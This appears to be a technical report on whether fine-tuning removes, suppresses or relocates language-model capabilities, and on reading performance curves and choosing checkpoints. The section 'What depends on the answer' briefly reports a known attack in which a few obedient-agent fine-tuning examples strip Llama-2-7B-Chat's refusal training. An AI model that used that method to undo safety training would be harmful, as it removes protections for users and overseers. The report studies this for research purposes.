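# Does fine-tuning remove a capability or relocate it? What performance across training checkpoints can and cannot show

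## What does it mean to remove, suppress or relocate a capability?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing (pretraining), then usually train it further on a smaller and narrower set of examples (fine-tuning). The model gets better at the new task, but often gets worse at something it could do before, such as writing a second language or recalling a store of facts. The old ability may be gone from the network. It may also still be in the network but go unused, depend on different parts of the network than before, or appear only when the prompt takes another form. What it would take to recover the ability depends heavily on which of these has happened.

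### Inside the model and along the training run

What a network can do depends on its weights, the numbers (often billions) that training adjusts. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The weights are arranged in layers, often several dozen, and at each layer the model computes a new list of numbers, called activations or internal states, for every token position. As Laubrock explains in *Represented but misread* (2026), the state at one position can draw on the states at earlier positions but not at later ones, and the model produces its answer from the state at the last position after the final layer. Anything the model computes about a name in the middle of a question must therefore reach that last position before it can affect the answer.

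At each training step, an algorithm called the optimizer adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the model's error on a batch of examples. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) reports that fine-tuning often uses a learning rate 10 to 1,000 times smaller than the pretraining average. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, fine-tuned speech-recognition models on Chinese dialects with 640 recordings per step, so one pass through 250,000 recordings took 391 steps. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved after a given number of steps, with step 0 as the model before fine-tuning. The performance trajectory is the score on a fixed test, plotted over successive checkpoints.

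Besides scoring a model's answers, researchers can examine its internals in several ways. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property, such as the truth of a statement, from a model's activations. If it works on fresh examples, the activations hold the information, whether or not the model uses it. Activation patching replaces chosen activations during a run with activations from another model, or from the same model on another input. If the answer changes accordingly, the replaced activations carry at least part of the behaviour. Layer exchange, also known as model stitching, builds a hybrid from the lower layers of one checkpoint and the upper layers of another. Testing hybrids that switch checkpoints at different layers shows at what depth a change lies.

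Swapping activations between two models makes sense only if both lay out their activations in much the same way, as models that share an ancestor often do. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) studied how models keep track of entities in a text. Patching activations from fine-tuned models into the base model, Llama-7B, improved its performance, and patching one group of attention heads (components that fetch information from other positions) was enough to bring it up to the fine-tuned level.

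### A model that stops giving birth dates

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment simple enough to use as an example throughout this report. They invented 200,000 people, each with attributes such as a birthday, a birth city and a university. They pretrained a model on statements about 100,000 of these people, then fine-tuned it to answer questions about the same people, such as Curtis Chase Emley's birth date. Next they fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to around 10%.

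From here on, a capability means what a model can do on a defined task under a stated way of prompting it or briefly retraining it. The score on one test is only evidence about that capability. Jain and colleagues go further and count a capability as present if a simple linear readout at some layer yields the right output, even when the model's own answer is wrong. They also tie every capability to a range of inputs. For example, an 8-bit adder can add only numbers of up to 8 bits. For recalling birth dates, the range is the 100,000 people in the pretraining data, and the prompt is a direct question.

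Removal means the information or computation behind the capability is gone. In the example, the weights would no longer link Emley's name to 28 May 1952, and relearning the date would take about as much training as learning it the first time.

Under suppression, the link is intact and in its original place, but the model no longer uses it to answer the question. Jain and colleagues call one mechanism for this a wrapper. They trained a model to count how often one token occurs in a string, then fine-tuned it to count a different token, using data in which the two counts always differed by the same amount. A model can solve this task by keeping the old counter and adding a constant at the end. The old skill then appears lost if we look only at the model's outputs, but removing a few weights or neurons often made the model use it again. A birth-date model with a wrapper might still look up the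 right date and then overwrite it with an answer in the style of the new task. Jain and colleagues contrast wrappers with two other possible effects of fine-tuning, which are deleting the old capability outright and amplifying a different one.

Relocation means the capability survives but now depends on something else. The word covers three different situations, and arguments about whether fine-tuning "moves" capabilities go wrong when people don't say which one they mean.

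A capability can relocate to different layers or components. For example, the middle layers might supply the birth dates before fine-tuning, and later layers might do so afterwards. Networks can have the spare capacity for such a move. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) reports on a transformer (the standard architecture of language models) whose first layer normally worked out the answer to a copying task. The attention component of the second layer could already do this too. When the researchers supplied it with clean inputs, it solved the task as well as the intact model did.

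Relocation to another token position means that the model holds or reads the information it needs at a different point in the prompt. For example, the birth date might at first be present in the states at the name, and after fine-tuning only in the states at the question's last words. A probe trained at the name would then fail, wrongly suggesting removal. Laubrock has evidence that fine-tuning can act on particular positions. He asked models whether a person or an AI had written German texts, and patched states between checkpoints from before and after supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers. In the two models he traced, from about the middle layers onward, patching the states at the question and answer cue after the text transferred the change in judgement to the other checkpoint, while patching the states at the text did not. The result doesn't show whether the answer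 had previously depended on other positions, so it falls somewhat short of a full case of relocation.

Relocation to another condition is a change in the circumstances in which a capability appears. For example, a model might fail on "What is the birth date of Curtis Chase Emley?" but still complete a biographical sentence about him correctly. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained a small model on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model almost stopped writing French in fewer than 100 steps, but a French passage helped it predict an English continuation for longer than that. One can fairly say both that fine-tuning suppressed the model's writing of French and that it relocated the knowledge of French to reading. The two descriptions overlap, and "relocation to another condition" adds information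 only when the researcher names the condition under which the capability appears.

### "Gone" depends on the retraining budget

A model can relearn any capability it once had. Even a network with random weights will learn to recite the birth dates of all 100,000 people if it is trained on the statements about them for enough steps. Saying that a capability is gone therefore means that a given number of retraining steps, on given examples and at a given learning rate, does not bring it back. The natural comparison is with a never-learned control, a comparable model that never had the capability and gets the same retraining. If the fine-tuned model needs *n* steps to reach a given score and the control needs *N*, removal means that *n* is close to *N*. If *n* is much smaller, something useful survived.

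The control isn't needed for arbitrary facts, because practice on one person's birthday doesn't reveal another's. Zheng and colleagues retrained their checkpoints on half of the old people and tested them on the other half, where a model without the facts would score close to zero. Checkpoints from the first 150 steps of the new task scored nearly 100%, and the one from its end still scored 96%. The scoring was also stricter for the recovered answers, which had to match in full, than for the failing ones, which had to match only in their first token. The control is essential for a general skill such as French, where practice on some sentences helps with all the others.

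The budget also makes removal a matter of degree. A model that relearns its old task in half the steps a control needs has lost only some of what it learned, so neither "removed" nor "intact" describes the capability accurately.

### When the score fell, and what became of the capability

When performance drops is a separate question from what happens to the capability. Here, "early" means within a small opening fraction of the fine-tuning run, as with the 150 steps above, and "gradual" means spread over much of the run. The combinations below use the birth dates example.

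| | Removed | Suppressed | Relocated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score fell early | The first steps scramble the weights that link names to dates | The model switches at once to another kind of answer; the dates stay in place | The model soon fails on direct questions but still completes biographical sentences |
| Score fell gradually | The links between names and dates decay over thousands of steps | A weak push, step after step, turns the model away from dates that it still holds | Other layers slowly take over the lookup, with errors during the changeover |

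Early suppression is the best documented of these. Besides the birth dates, the evidence includes the main experiment of Luo and colleagues, who used an artificial grammar to know exactly what the model had to represent. Each symbol of the grammar could expand in six interchangeable ways, and fine-tuning used only three of them. The share of the other three, the deleted expansions, in the model's output fell quickly from one half to near zero. Inside the network, however, a deleted expansion and a permitted one with the same meaning continued to produce almost the same state for orders of magnitude more steps. The French model belongs in the same row, under suppression if judged by its writing and under relocation if judged by its reading.

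If fine-tuning continues for long enough, the internal states change as well, and the model gradually loses the ability to understand the deleted expansions when they appear in the preceding text. This is the clearest candidate for gradual removal. In the French experiment, retraining restored the language immediately if it was done before this later phase, but much less readily if it was done afterward.

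Luo and colleagues attribute the two speeds to two kinds of movement in the weights. With the optimizer they used, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate η. If the steps keep going in one direction, the weight moves about η*t* in *t* steps, so the number of steps needed to cover a given distance is proportional to 1/η. If the steps go in random directions, most of the movement cancels out and the distance grows only as η√*t*, so the number of steps needed is proportional to 1/η². Over a tenfold range of learning rates, the time to suppression scaled as 1/η and the time for the internal states to decay scaled as 1/η². A learning rate ten times lower therefore delays suppression about tenfold and decay about a hundredfold.

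The formulas fill two more cells of the grid. Suppression doesn't have to be quick. At a low enough learning rate, the model would lose the same ability to write French gradually over a long run while keeping its ability to read French. That is gradual suppression, and it is also gradual relocation if relocation means moving to another condition. There is less evidence for a gradual move to another place in the model. The spare component in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* makes such a move possible, but testing what a component could do doesn't show that the model came to rely on it.

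Early removal is possible in principle, since one step at an extremely high learning rate would turn the weights into noise. Whether it happens in practice is harder to establish. At the highest learning rate that Wang and colleagues tried, 10⁻³, all three of their speech models began to make far more errors within a few steps and never returned to their starting level. They exchanged layers between the damaged checkpoints and the original, and found no region of the network whose replacement restored recognition. They describe this as close to a global loss of usable computation. They did not retrain from those checkpoints to see what came back, so the result is only a candidate for early removal.

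A model's place in the grid depends on the checkpoint and the test. The French model's capability counts as suppressed after 100 steps of English training and is much closer to removed later on. Its writing scores across checkpoints can't show this change, because the model had already stopped writing French by step 100.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Researchers observed the early, steep kind of loss before language models existed. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums with the number one until it made no mistakes, and then on sums with the number two. *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989) reports that its score on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after one run through the twos and to 30% after two. By 15 runs it got none of them right, according to the review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist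 networks* (French, 1999). People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget parts of the first, but slowly, which is why the network's loss is called catastrophic. French attributes the loss to the networks' shared weights, which are also what makes them useful. A single set of weights holds everything the network has learned, so a change made for one item can disturb all the others.

Researchers almost immediately questioned the word "forgetting". Hermann Ebbinghaus, who studied his own memory in the 1880s, had found that he could relearn a list he could no longer recite in less time than he had first needed to learn it. Hetherington and Seidenberg tested McCloskey and Cohen's network for the same effect and found that it relearned the sums it had lost faster than it learned new ones of the same difficulty. French adds that later work found cases where the loss was more severe.

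### What depends on the answer

Suppression is a weak result for a developer who fine-tunes a model not to give dangerous help. Anyone who can fine-tune the model further may undo the suppression with little data, and Jain and colleagues warn that this can happen by accident, through training on a task that seems unrelated to safety. Zheng and colleagues repeated a known attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which its developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. Ten rounds of training on ten examples that recast the model as an absolutely obedient agent cut its safety score from 100% to 0%. Relocation to another condition creates a different problem, because the model passes every test that uses the old prompts but fails when a user happens to write a prompt that meets the new condition.

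Someone who wants to keep a capability would rather have fine-tuning suppress it than remove it. In the same experiment, ten examples of refusals brought the safety score back to about 99%, so the developer did not have to repeat the expensive original training. If fine-tuning had removed the capacity to refuse, the developer would have needed the old training data, or something like it, and a budget close to the original one.

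## What can a performance curve show on its own?

A developer who wants to know whether fine-tuning removed, suppressed or relocated a capability usually starts with the easiest evidence to get, a plot of the old task's score over successive checkpoints. The plot shows fairly well when performance fell, but it doesn't show why, because each score depends on two quantities and the test measures only their product.

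### One score, two unknowns

Let *P*(*t*) be the share of test questions that the model answers correctly after *t* steps of fine-tuning. Let *K*(*t*) be the share of questions whose answers the model still holds in its weights in some usable form, and let *A*(*t*) be the share of those retained answers that the test brings out. If we ignore lucky guesses for now,

*P*(*t*) = *K*(*t*) × *A*(*t*).

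Suppose a model's score on a 1,000-question test falls from 1.0 to 0.1, so it now gets 100 questions right. It may have kept only those 100 answers and still give all of them (*K* = 0.1, *A* = 1), or it may have kept all 1,000 and give only a tenth of them (*K* = 1, *A* = 0.1). Mixtures such as *K* = 0.5 and *A* = 0.2 give the same score. Testing more checkpoints doesn't help, because each one adds one score and two new unknowns.

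When *K* = 1, the answers may be suppressed or relocated. If they have relocated to another condition, *A* depends on the prompt. It might be 0.1 for direct questions and 0.9 for half-finished sentences, and a second test with the other kind of prompt would reveal this. A move to other layers is harder to detect, because a test of answers measures only the last layer's output. If the new layers take over without interruption, *A* stays at 1 and the curve stays flat at 100%.

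In the formula, *A* cannot exceed 1, so *K* is at least as large as *P*. A score is therefore a lower bound on what the model retains, and a high score is evidence against removal. With several tests, the share of questions that the model gets right on at least one of them is a better lower bound. No test of this kind gives an upper bound, so a low score is compatible with anything from removal to full retention.

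Zheng and colleagues instead write the relation as a sum, Task Performance = Task Alignment + Underlying Knowledge, where task alignment is the model's ability to apply its knowledge to the task. The sum is a fine reminder that performance has two components, but like the product, it doesn't identify which one caused a fall. Taken literally, it gives a score above zero to a model that answers in perfect form but has none of the facts, whereas the product gives that model zero. The product also implies that losing access lowers the score more when the model retains more knowledge. Halving *A* from 1 to 0.5 lowers the score by 50 points if *K* = 1 and by 10 points if *K* = 0.2.

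### When, how fast, and whether it reversed

A curve can show that a model gained a capability during training and later lost it, which a single test at the end cannot. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026) fine-tuned a model that matches images to text, using photographs of birds labelled only with species names. They then tested it on other species, using descriptions that left out the names. Its score rose from about 14% to a peak of roughly 16 to 18%, but it had lost essentially all of that gain by the checkpoint that was best at matching photographs to species names, which is the one a developer would have picked. A single test at that checkpoint would have suggested that fine-tuning had never improved the skill.

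The same work shows that the point at which a model starts to get worse depends on the test used to measure it. One model was trained with a method that made it rely less on names. Its score on descriptions of unfamiliar species peaked around epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), while its score on the names of species it was trained on peaked at epoch 60.

The estimate of the onset is also only as precise as the checkpoint spacing. If the score is 70% at one checkpoint and zero at the next, 470 steps later, the fall may have taken ten steps or all 470.

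A steep fall in performance on its own favours neither removal nor relocation. Zheng and colleagues considered it unreasonable that 150 steps could wipe out the knowledge behind 100,000 invented biographies. This was sensible, since their fine-tuning started at a learning rate 200 times lower than their pretraining did, but it was still only an expectation, and a higher learning rate would have weakened it.

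### Scores that fall to zero and come back

A reversal is more informative. Suppose the score is low at step *s* and higher at a later step *t*. If nothing in the training between them could have taught the missing answers, then *K* cannot have risen, so *K*(*s*) ≥ *K*(*t*) ≥ *P*(*t*). The later score is therefore a lower bound on what the model retained at step *s*. This is the strongest inference about retention that a curve allows, and it depends entirely on ruling out that the training taught those answers.

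The TRACE benchmark (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) has eight tasks for a model to learn one after another, with 5,000 training examples each. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on one task at a time and, after each one, scored it on every task learned so far. Three of the tasks matter most here. In C-STANCE, the model labels Chinese microblog posts as for, against or neutral towards some target (*Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers*, 2026). In FOMC, it labels statements by central bankers as hawkish (in favour of high interest rates), dovish (in favour of low ones) or neutral (*Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, 2026). ScienceQA contains school science questions.

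| Task just learned | C-STANCE score (%) | FOMC score (%) | ScienceQA score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-STANCE | 56.58 | – | – |
| FOMC | 37.87 | 71.25 | – |
| MeetingBank (meeting summaries) | 36.51 | 29.81 | – |
| Py150 (code completion) | 44.10 | 37.06 | – |
| ScienceQA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 59.34 |
| NumGLUE-cm (arithmetic) | 41.79 | 62.41 | 24.50 |
| NumGLUE-ds (arithmetic) | 43.34 | 66.60 | 22.41 |
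| 20Minuten (German simplification) | 45.92 | 56.42 | 23.92 |

Both stance tasks fell to exactly zero after ScienceQA and recovered after a round of arithmetic. To interpret these scores, we have to account for guessing again. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) corrects for guessing by assuming that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the *k* options at random. If the model knows a share *R* of the answers, its score is *P* = *R* + (1 − *R*)/*k*, so *R* = (*kP* − 1)/(*k* − 1). In the terms used here, *R* is the product *K* × *A*, with lucky guesses removed.

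With three labels, blind guessing scores about 33%. TRACE balanced the classes in its samples, so repeating a single label should score about the same. Corrected for guessing, the FOMC score starts at 57%, is down to 6% before ScienceQA, and returns to 44% and then 50% after the two arithmetic tasks. This substantial recovery suggests that the model still had much of the skill even in the two stages before the zero, when it was doing about as well as chance. The corrected C-STANCE score starts at 35% and returns to only 13%. Random guessing among the valid labels would produce most of the rebound in the uncorrected score, so the rebound is weak evidence of how well the model still understood the posts.

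A model that had forgotten everything but still named one of the three labels would score about a third, so the zeros need explaining. The most likely cause is the form of the answers. *SAE-FD* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's official scoring requires answers to C-STANCE and FOMC to match the reference exactly, but checks only the first character of answers to ScienceQA. ScienceQA's training answers include explanations, while those of the arithmetic tasks are bare numbers. After training on ScienceQA, the model may have added an explanation to every label and so failed every exact match, until the arithmetic training brought back short answers. Zheng and colleagues followed the benchmark's settings, so this explanation fits their results, but confirming it would require reading the model's outputs.

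The arithmetic training seems unlikely to have taught the lost skill again, because it's hard to see how sums could teach a model what counts as a hawkish statement or how to judge opinions in Chinese. Another run by Zheng and colleagues also counts against this explanation. When they froze the model's bottom layer after the first task, the model scored 54% on FOMC after ScienceQA, and the same arithmetic training raised that score by only 5 points, compared with 62 in the ordinary run. This evidence is weak, though, because a model that can already do a task has less room to improve.

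A better objection is that Llama-3-8B-Instruct may already have learned to tell hawkish statements from dovish ones in pretraining, before it was trained on TRACE. The rebound would then show that this earlier ability survived, but not whether anything added by the FOMC stage did. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that TRACE may overlap with pretraining and that its tasks may overlap with one another, and they built their synthetic biographies to avoid these overlaps. One control would be a copy of the original model trained on every task except FOMC and then tested on FOMC, but their task-by-task results include no such model. If that copy also scored around 62%, the rebound would not show whether the effects of FOMC training had lasted.

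The rebound therefore supports only the claim that an ability to classify these statements, whatever its origin, remained when the score was zero. It doesn't show whether that ability returned by its old route through the network or by a new one.

The inference also doesn't work in reverse, because a score can stay low even if the capability remains. ScienceQA dropped to about 24% after the first arithmetic task and stayed there. The capability may have been removed, or it may have been suppressed and the last two tasks didn't happen to lift the suppression.

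### How scoring shapes the curve

Once a score has fallen to zero or the level of guessing, the model can lose more of what it retained without the score dropping further. Guessing also produces apparent losses. Harmon and colleagues point out that if two models answer yes-or-no questions by coin flip, the first will be right and the second wrong on a quarter of the items, although neither knew any of the answers.

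All-or-nothing scoring can make a steady decline look like a collapse. If an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability *p*¹⁰. As *p* falls from 0.98 to 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, the share of fully correct answers falls from 82% to 35%, 11% and 3%. Most of that drop happens while the model still gets at least 80% of tokens right.

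Scoring only the first token has the opposite fault, since it gives credit for answers the model doesn't know. For the forgetting curve in their biography experiment, Zheng and colleagues used the probability the model assigned to the correct first token. Birthdays in that data start with the month, so a model that knew only the form of the answer would still assign about 8% to the right one. Partial credit is even easier to get for universities, because 115 of the 300 names begin with "University of". Some of the 10% that remained after the collapse may therefore reflect knowledge of the format. By the end of the new task, the first-token score had risen to about 20%. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 11% in the paper's comparison of training methods, which by default counts only exact matches.

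Changes in answer format can affect nearly every question at once, as they probably did in TRACE. Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 pairs of models before and after further training and found milder cases when they read the outputs. When asked about the US president, a model specialised in programming might add code after its reply, and sometimes the answer was inside the code, where the scorer had trouble finding it. A few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem. A mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, seemed to have forgotten things in every category they tested, mainly because it followed the prompt poorly. Sometimes it produced random text in several languages. In the formula, these problems lower *A* but do not change *K*. Reading a few dozen wrong answers, or rescoring them with a more lenient rule, is an easy way to find out how much of a fall comes from the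 scorer.

Training curves often show loss instead of accuracy. For a single question, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer, so it can change even when the model's first choice doesn't. Suppose there are two possible answers and the probability of the correct one falls from 0.95 to 0.55 and then to 0.45. The loss rises from 0.05 to 0.60 and then to 0.80, but accuracy on that question stays at 100% until the second, smaller change, when it drops to zero. A sudden fall in accuracy can therefore come at the end of a long decline in that probability, which the loss would have shown from the start.

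Loss doesn't separate *K* from *A* any better than accuracy does, because a model that tends to answer in a different style also gives the correct answer a low probability. Loss can even rise while accuracy improves. After the first 150 steps of the biography experiment, loss on the old questions dipped slightly and then increased, while first-token accuracy rose slowly.

A score based on ranking depends on the wrong answers as well as the right ones. In one decline that Onda and colleagues examined in detail, the images moved closer to their correct descriptions late in training, but the score fell because they moved even closer to the competing descriptions.

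### What a plateau can hide

The old capability can change while the curve stays flat. Suppose that over three checkpoints *K* falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 while *A* rises from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.4. The model loses three quarters of what it knew and gets better at expressing the rest, but the score, *K* × *A*, stays at 10%. This is plausible in practice because a new task in a similar format can restore the habit of answering while its content overwrites the old facts. A mild version of this pattern occurred late in the biography experiment, when the first-token score doubled while the accuracy that retraining could restore fell by a few points.

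Averaging over questions hides another kind of cancellation. If 200 of 1,000 answers go from right to wrong and another 200 go from wrong to right, the average stays the same. Harmon and colleagues count the two changes separately because remembering one president doesn't make up for forgetting another. In base models that developers had trained to reason step by step, for example, the researchers found large gains in mathematics and logic alongside substantial losses in questions about culture. Anyone who saves the individual answers at each checkpoint can count these changes without further testing. But saved answers don't show whether *K* is falling while *A* rises, because a wrong answer looks the same whether the model has lost the fact or merely fails to produce it.

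## How closely must the first training steps be sampled?

Researchers who train one network on a series of tasks have usually tested it at the end of each task. In *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) tested after every weight update instead. Accuracy on the old tasks fell steeply just after each change of task and then partly recovered, often before the usual test would have been run. They named this pattern the stability gap. It is an example of a trough, a drop early in training followed by full or partial recovery before that training ends.

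### The stability gap

The experiments used image classifiers, which are far smaller than language models. Split-MNIST divides the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. Split-CIFAR10 does the same with ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and Split-MiniImagenet divides 100 classes into 20 tasks. In Mini-DomainNet, the classes stay the same but the picture style changes, for example from clip art to sketches. Training on each task lasted roughly 200 to 500 updates. The main experiments also used experience replay, a standard remedy for forgetting that stores some old examples and mixes them into every batch.

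To find out how often one must test, De Lange and colleagues recorded the lowest accuracy on each old task and averaged these values across tasks.

| Benchmark | Lowest accuracy, testing every update (%) | Every 10 updates (%) | Every 100 updates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-MNIST | 73.0 | 77.4 | 91.3 |
| Split-CIFAR10 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Split-MiniImagenet | 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Mini-DomainNet | 9.6 | 11.0 | 15.8 |

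On Split-MNIST, testing every 100 updates would have missed 18 points of the drop in accuracy. Test frequency mattered much less on Split-CIFAR10, because accuracy was also close to zero at some of the sparse test points. Even there, testing every 100 updates missed one task's fall to zero in two of five runs. How much of a drop infrequent tests miss depends on how long accuracy stays low, and nobody knows that before sampling finely at least once.

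The trough was deeper when the tasks were less alike. In a version of MNIST where each new task rotated the digits further, increasing the rotation from 10 to 80 degrees per task lowered the final average accuracy by 6.6 points but the lowest accuracy by 25 points, from 94.3% to 69.2%. De Lange and colleagues also found the gap with methods that penalize changes to the network's outputs or to its most important weights.

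Plain fine-tuning, with no stored examples, produced lasting losses instead of troughs, but these losses could also be very fast. On Split-MNIST, the largest fall within any ten consecutive tests averaged 86 points, and widening the window to 100 tests barely increased it. On Split-MiniImagenet, the largest fall averaged 28 points within ten tests and 53 within 100.

De Lange and colleagues propose an explanation for the gap based on the gradient, the slope of the error that determines each update. With replay, the gradient is a weighted sum of a part from the new task and a part from the old. When training on the old task ends, the network is near a minimum of the old error, so the old part is almost zero. The first updates therefore depend almost entirely on the new task, even though every batch contains old examples. The old examples produce a gradient large enough to pull the network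 back only after those updates have damaged performance on the old task.

### Full replay does not close the gap

Storing too few old examples for replay deepens the trough, but it can't be the only cause. In *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023) kept all the old training data and, at every step, drew as many examples from each earlier task as from the new one. Accuracy on the first task still dropped sharply when a new task began. On Domain CIFAR, where each task contains different members of the same 20 broad categories, the lowest accuracy averaged 42.9%, compared with a final average of 52.4%. With only 100 stored examples per class and task, the lowest accuracy was 33.2%.

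Hess and colleagues blame the route the weights take during training. They cite earlier work that found a path from the old solution to one that handles both tasks, with low error on the old task all along it. Ordinary training doesn't follow that path. They tried to steer training by removing the part of each update that conflicted with the old tasks, but this brought no consistent benefit.

Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, had more success by making the change of task less abrupt. Their method trains on a mixture of the old and new objectives,

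*J* = (1 − *α*) *J*(old) + *α* *J*(new),

and raises *α* steadily from 0 to 1 over a chosen number of steps. On Split-CIFAR-10 they applied the same idea to individual examples, which entered training with a weight of zero and gained weight gradually. Accuracy on the previous tasks dropped much less than after an abrupt switch. This fits the gradient explanation, since the new task no longer dominates the first updates.

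A trough doesn't always appear, either. Hess and colleagues saw no clear gap on their natural-image benchmarks when the network passed through the data only once. Those runs also used smaller batches and a learning rate ten times lower, so we can't tell which change made the difference.

### Choosing the checkpoints

In the speech experiments of Wang and colleagues, one pass through the data takes 391 steps. If the score in such a run fell at step 1 and recovered by step 11, saving every 50 steps and at the end would miss the dip, because none of the nine checkpoints would lie between steps 1 and 10. If the dip could start at any step, this schedule would catch it about one time in five. But the task always changes at step 0, so repeating the run with the same schedule doesn't help.

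Saving a checkpoint every ten steps requires 41 evaluations and samples this trough only at step 10, when the score may already have mostly recovered. Evaluations are more useful where the score is likely to change fastest. Saving every step from 0 to 10, then steps 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 391, requires 17 evaluations. Because each later checkpoint comes at roughly twice the step number of the one before, a run of 10,000 steps needs only 22.

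Doubling the step number at each checkpoint dates a lasting fall in performance to within a factor of about two, which is usually enough for slow drift. But the gaps become long, and a trough that began at step 129 and ended at step 255 would be missed by checkpoints at steps 128 and 256. Another stretch of dense sampling is therefore needed after any abrupt change in training, such as a new dataset or a jump in the learning rate. In the TRACE runs of the previous section, that would mean one after each of the seven changes of task.

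Bisection saves work by testing fewer checkpoints, but it can miss a temporary drop in the score. If the scores at steps 0 and 50 differ, testing step 25 helps locate the fall. If they are the same, bisection stops there, even though the score may have fallen and recovered between them.

Storage can be a bigger constraint than testing. At two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes, so saving 17 checkpoints takes 272 gigabytes and saving all 392 states takes about 6.3 terabytes. Computing the loss on one fixed batch of old examples at every step, and saving only that number, can supplement the checkpoints with little extra storage.

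### How many questions per checkpoint?

Frequent testing is of little use if each score is too noisy. If a model has a true accuracy *p* and answers *n* independent questions, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

When two checkpoints answer different questions, the standard error of the difference is about √2 times as large. A drop is significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 of these larger errors. At an accuracy of around 50%, where the noise is greatest, this gives:

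| Questions per checkpoint | Standard error (points) | Smallest significant drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 13.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

These are the smallest measured drops that count as significant. A true drop of that size would reach significance only about half the time. A true drop would have to be about 1.4 times as large to reach significance four times out of five.

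Asking every checkpoint the same questions can detect smaller drops than asking each one different questions. If a share *b* of the answers goes from right to wrong and a share *c* goes from wrong to right, the drop is *b* − *c* and its standard error is √((*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²)/*n*), where *n* is the number of questions. Suppose that out of 1,000 questions, 30 answers get worse and 10 get better. The drop is 2 points with a standard error of 0.63, so it is clearly significant. If each checkpoint got a different set of 1,000 questions and accuracy was near 90%, a drop would have to be at least about 2.6 points to be significant.

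Dense sampling also creates a problem, because the lowest of many noisy scores tends to be too low. If a model's accuracy stays at 50% and 17 checkpoints each answer 100 fresh questions, the lowest score will be about 9 points too low on average, which looks like a trough. De Lange and colleagues found a bias in this direction when they used smaller test sets. On Split-MiniImagenet, the largest drop within 100 tests averaged 64.2 points on the full test set, 64.6 with 1,000 images per task and 71.6 with 100. A simple safeguard is to retest the lowest checkpoint on questions that weren't used to find it.

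Testing with more questions doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. The lowest accuracy on Split-MNIST had a standard deviation of 4.4 points across five random seeds, so the lowest accuracy in one run is weak evidence of how low the next run will go.

### Steps or summed learning rates?

The same event can look early or late depending on the horizontal axis. If the timing depends on how far the weights travel, as in Luo and colleagues' account of suppression, the better axis is the sum of the learning rates so far.

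Two of the experiments already described seem to agree. The fall on the invented biographies took about 150 steps at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, for a summed learning rate of 7.5 × 10⁻⁴. The speech models' errors peaked after three to six steps at 10⁻⁴, for a sum between 3 × 10⁻⁴ and 6 × 10⁻⁴. The step counts differ by a factor of 25 to 50, but the sums differ by a factor of 2.5 at most.

Distance alone does not explain the timing in the speech models. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, their errors also peaked near steps 4 to 5, when the summed rate was only about 4 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵. If distance set the timing, the peak would have come around steps 30 to 60. The number of steps predicts the peak much better for these models, and the match with the biographies may be a coincidence between two very different experiments. The number of steps may matter because optimizers such as Adam average the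 gradient over a fixed number of recent steps, about ten at the usual setting, whatever the learning rate.

Since neither axis fits all the evidence, it makes sense to report both, which takes no extra work if the training log records the learning rate at every step. Luo and colleagues found that the timing of the slow internal decay scales as 1/η², so the natural axis for that decay is the sum of the squared learning rates, which can be computed from the same log. The batch size belongs in the report too, because five steps mean 3,200 recordings in the speech experiments but would mean only 640 examples with batches of 128. A logarithmic axis makes the plot clearer, because the first ten of 391 steps take up less than 3% of the width of a linear one.

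The 17-evaluation schedule works reasonably well under either view. If a lower learning rate moved a trough from steps 3 to 6 to steps 30 to 60, the checkpoint at step 32 would still fall inside it.

### Warm-up and loss spikes

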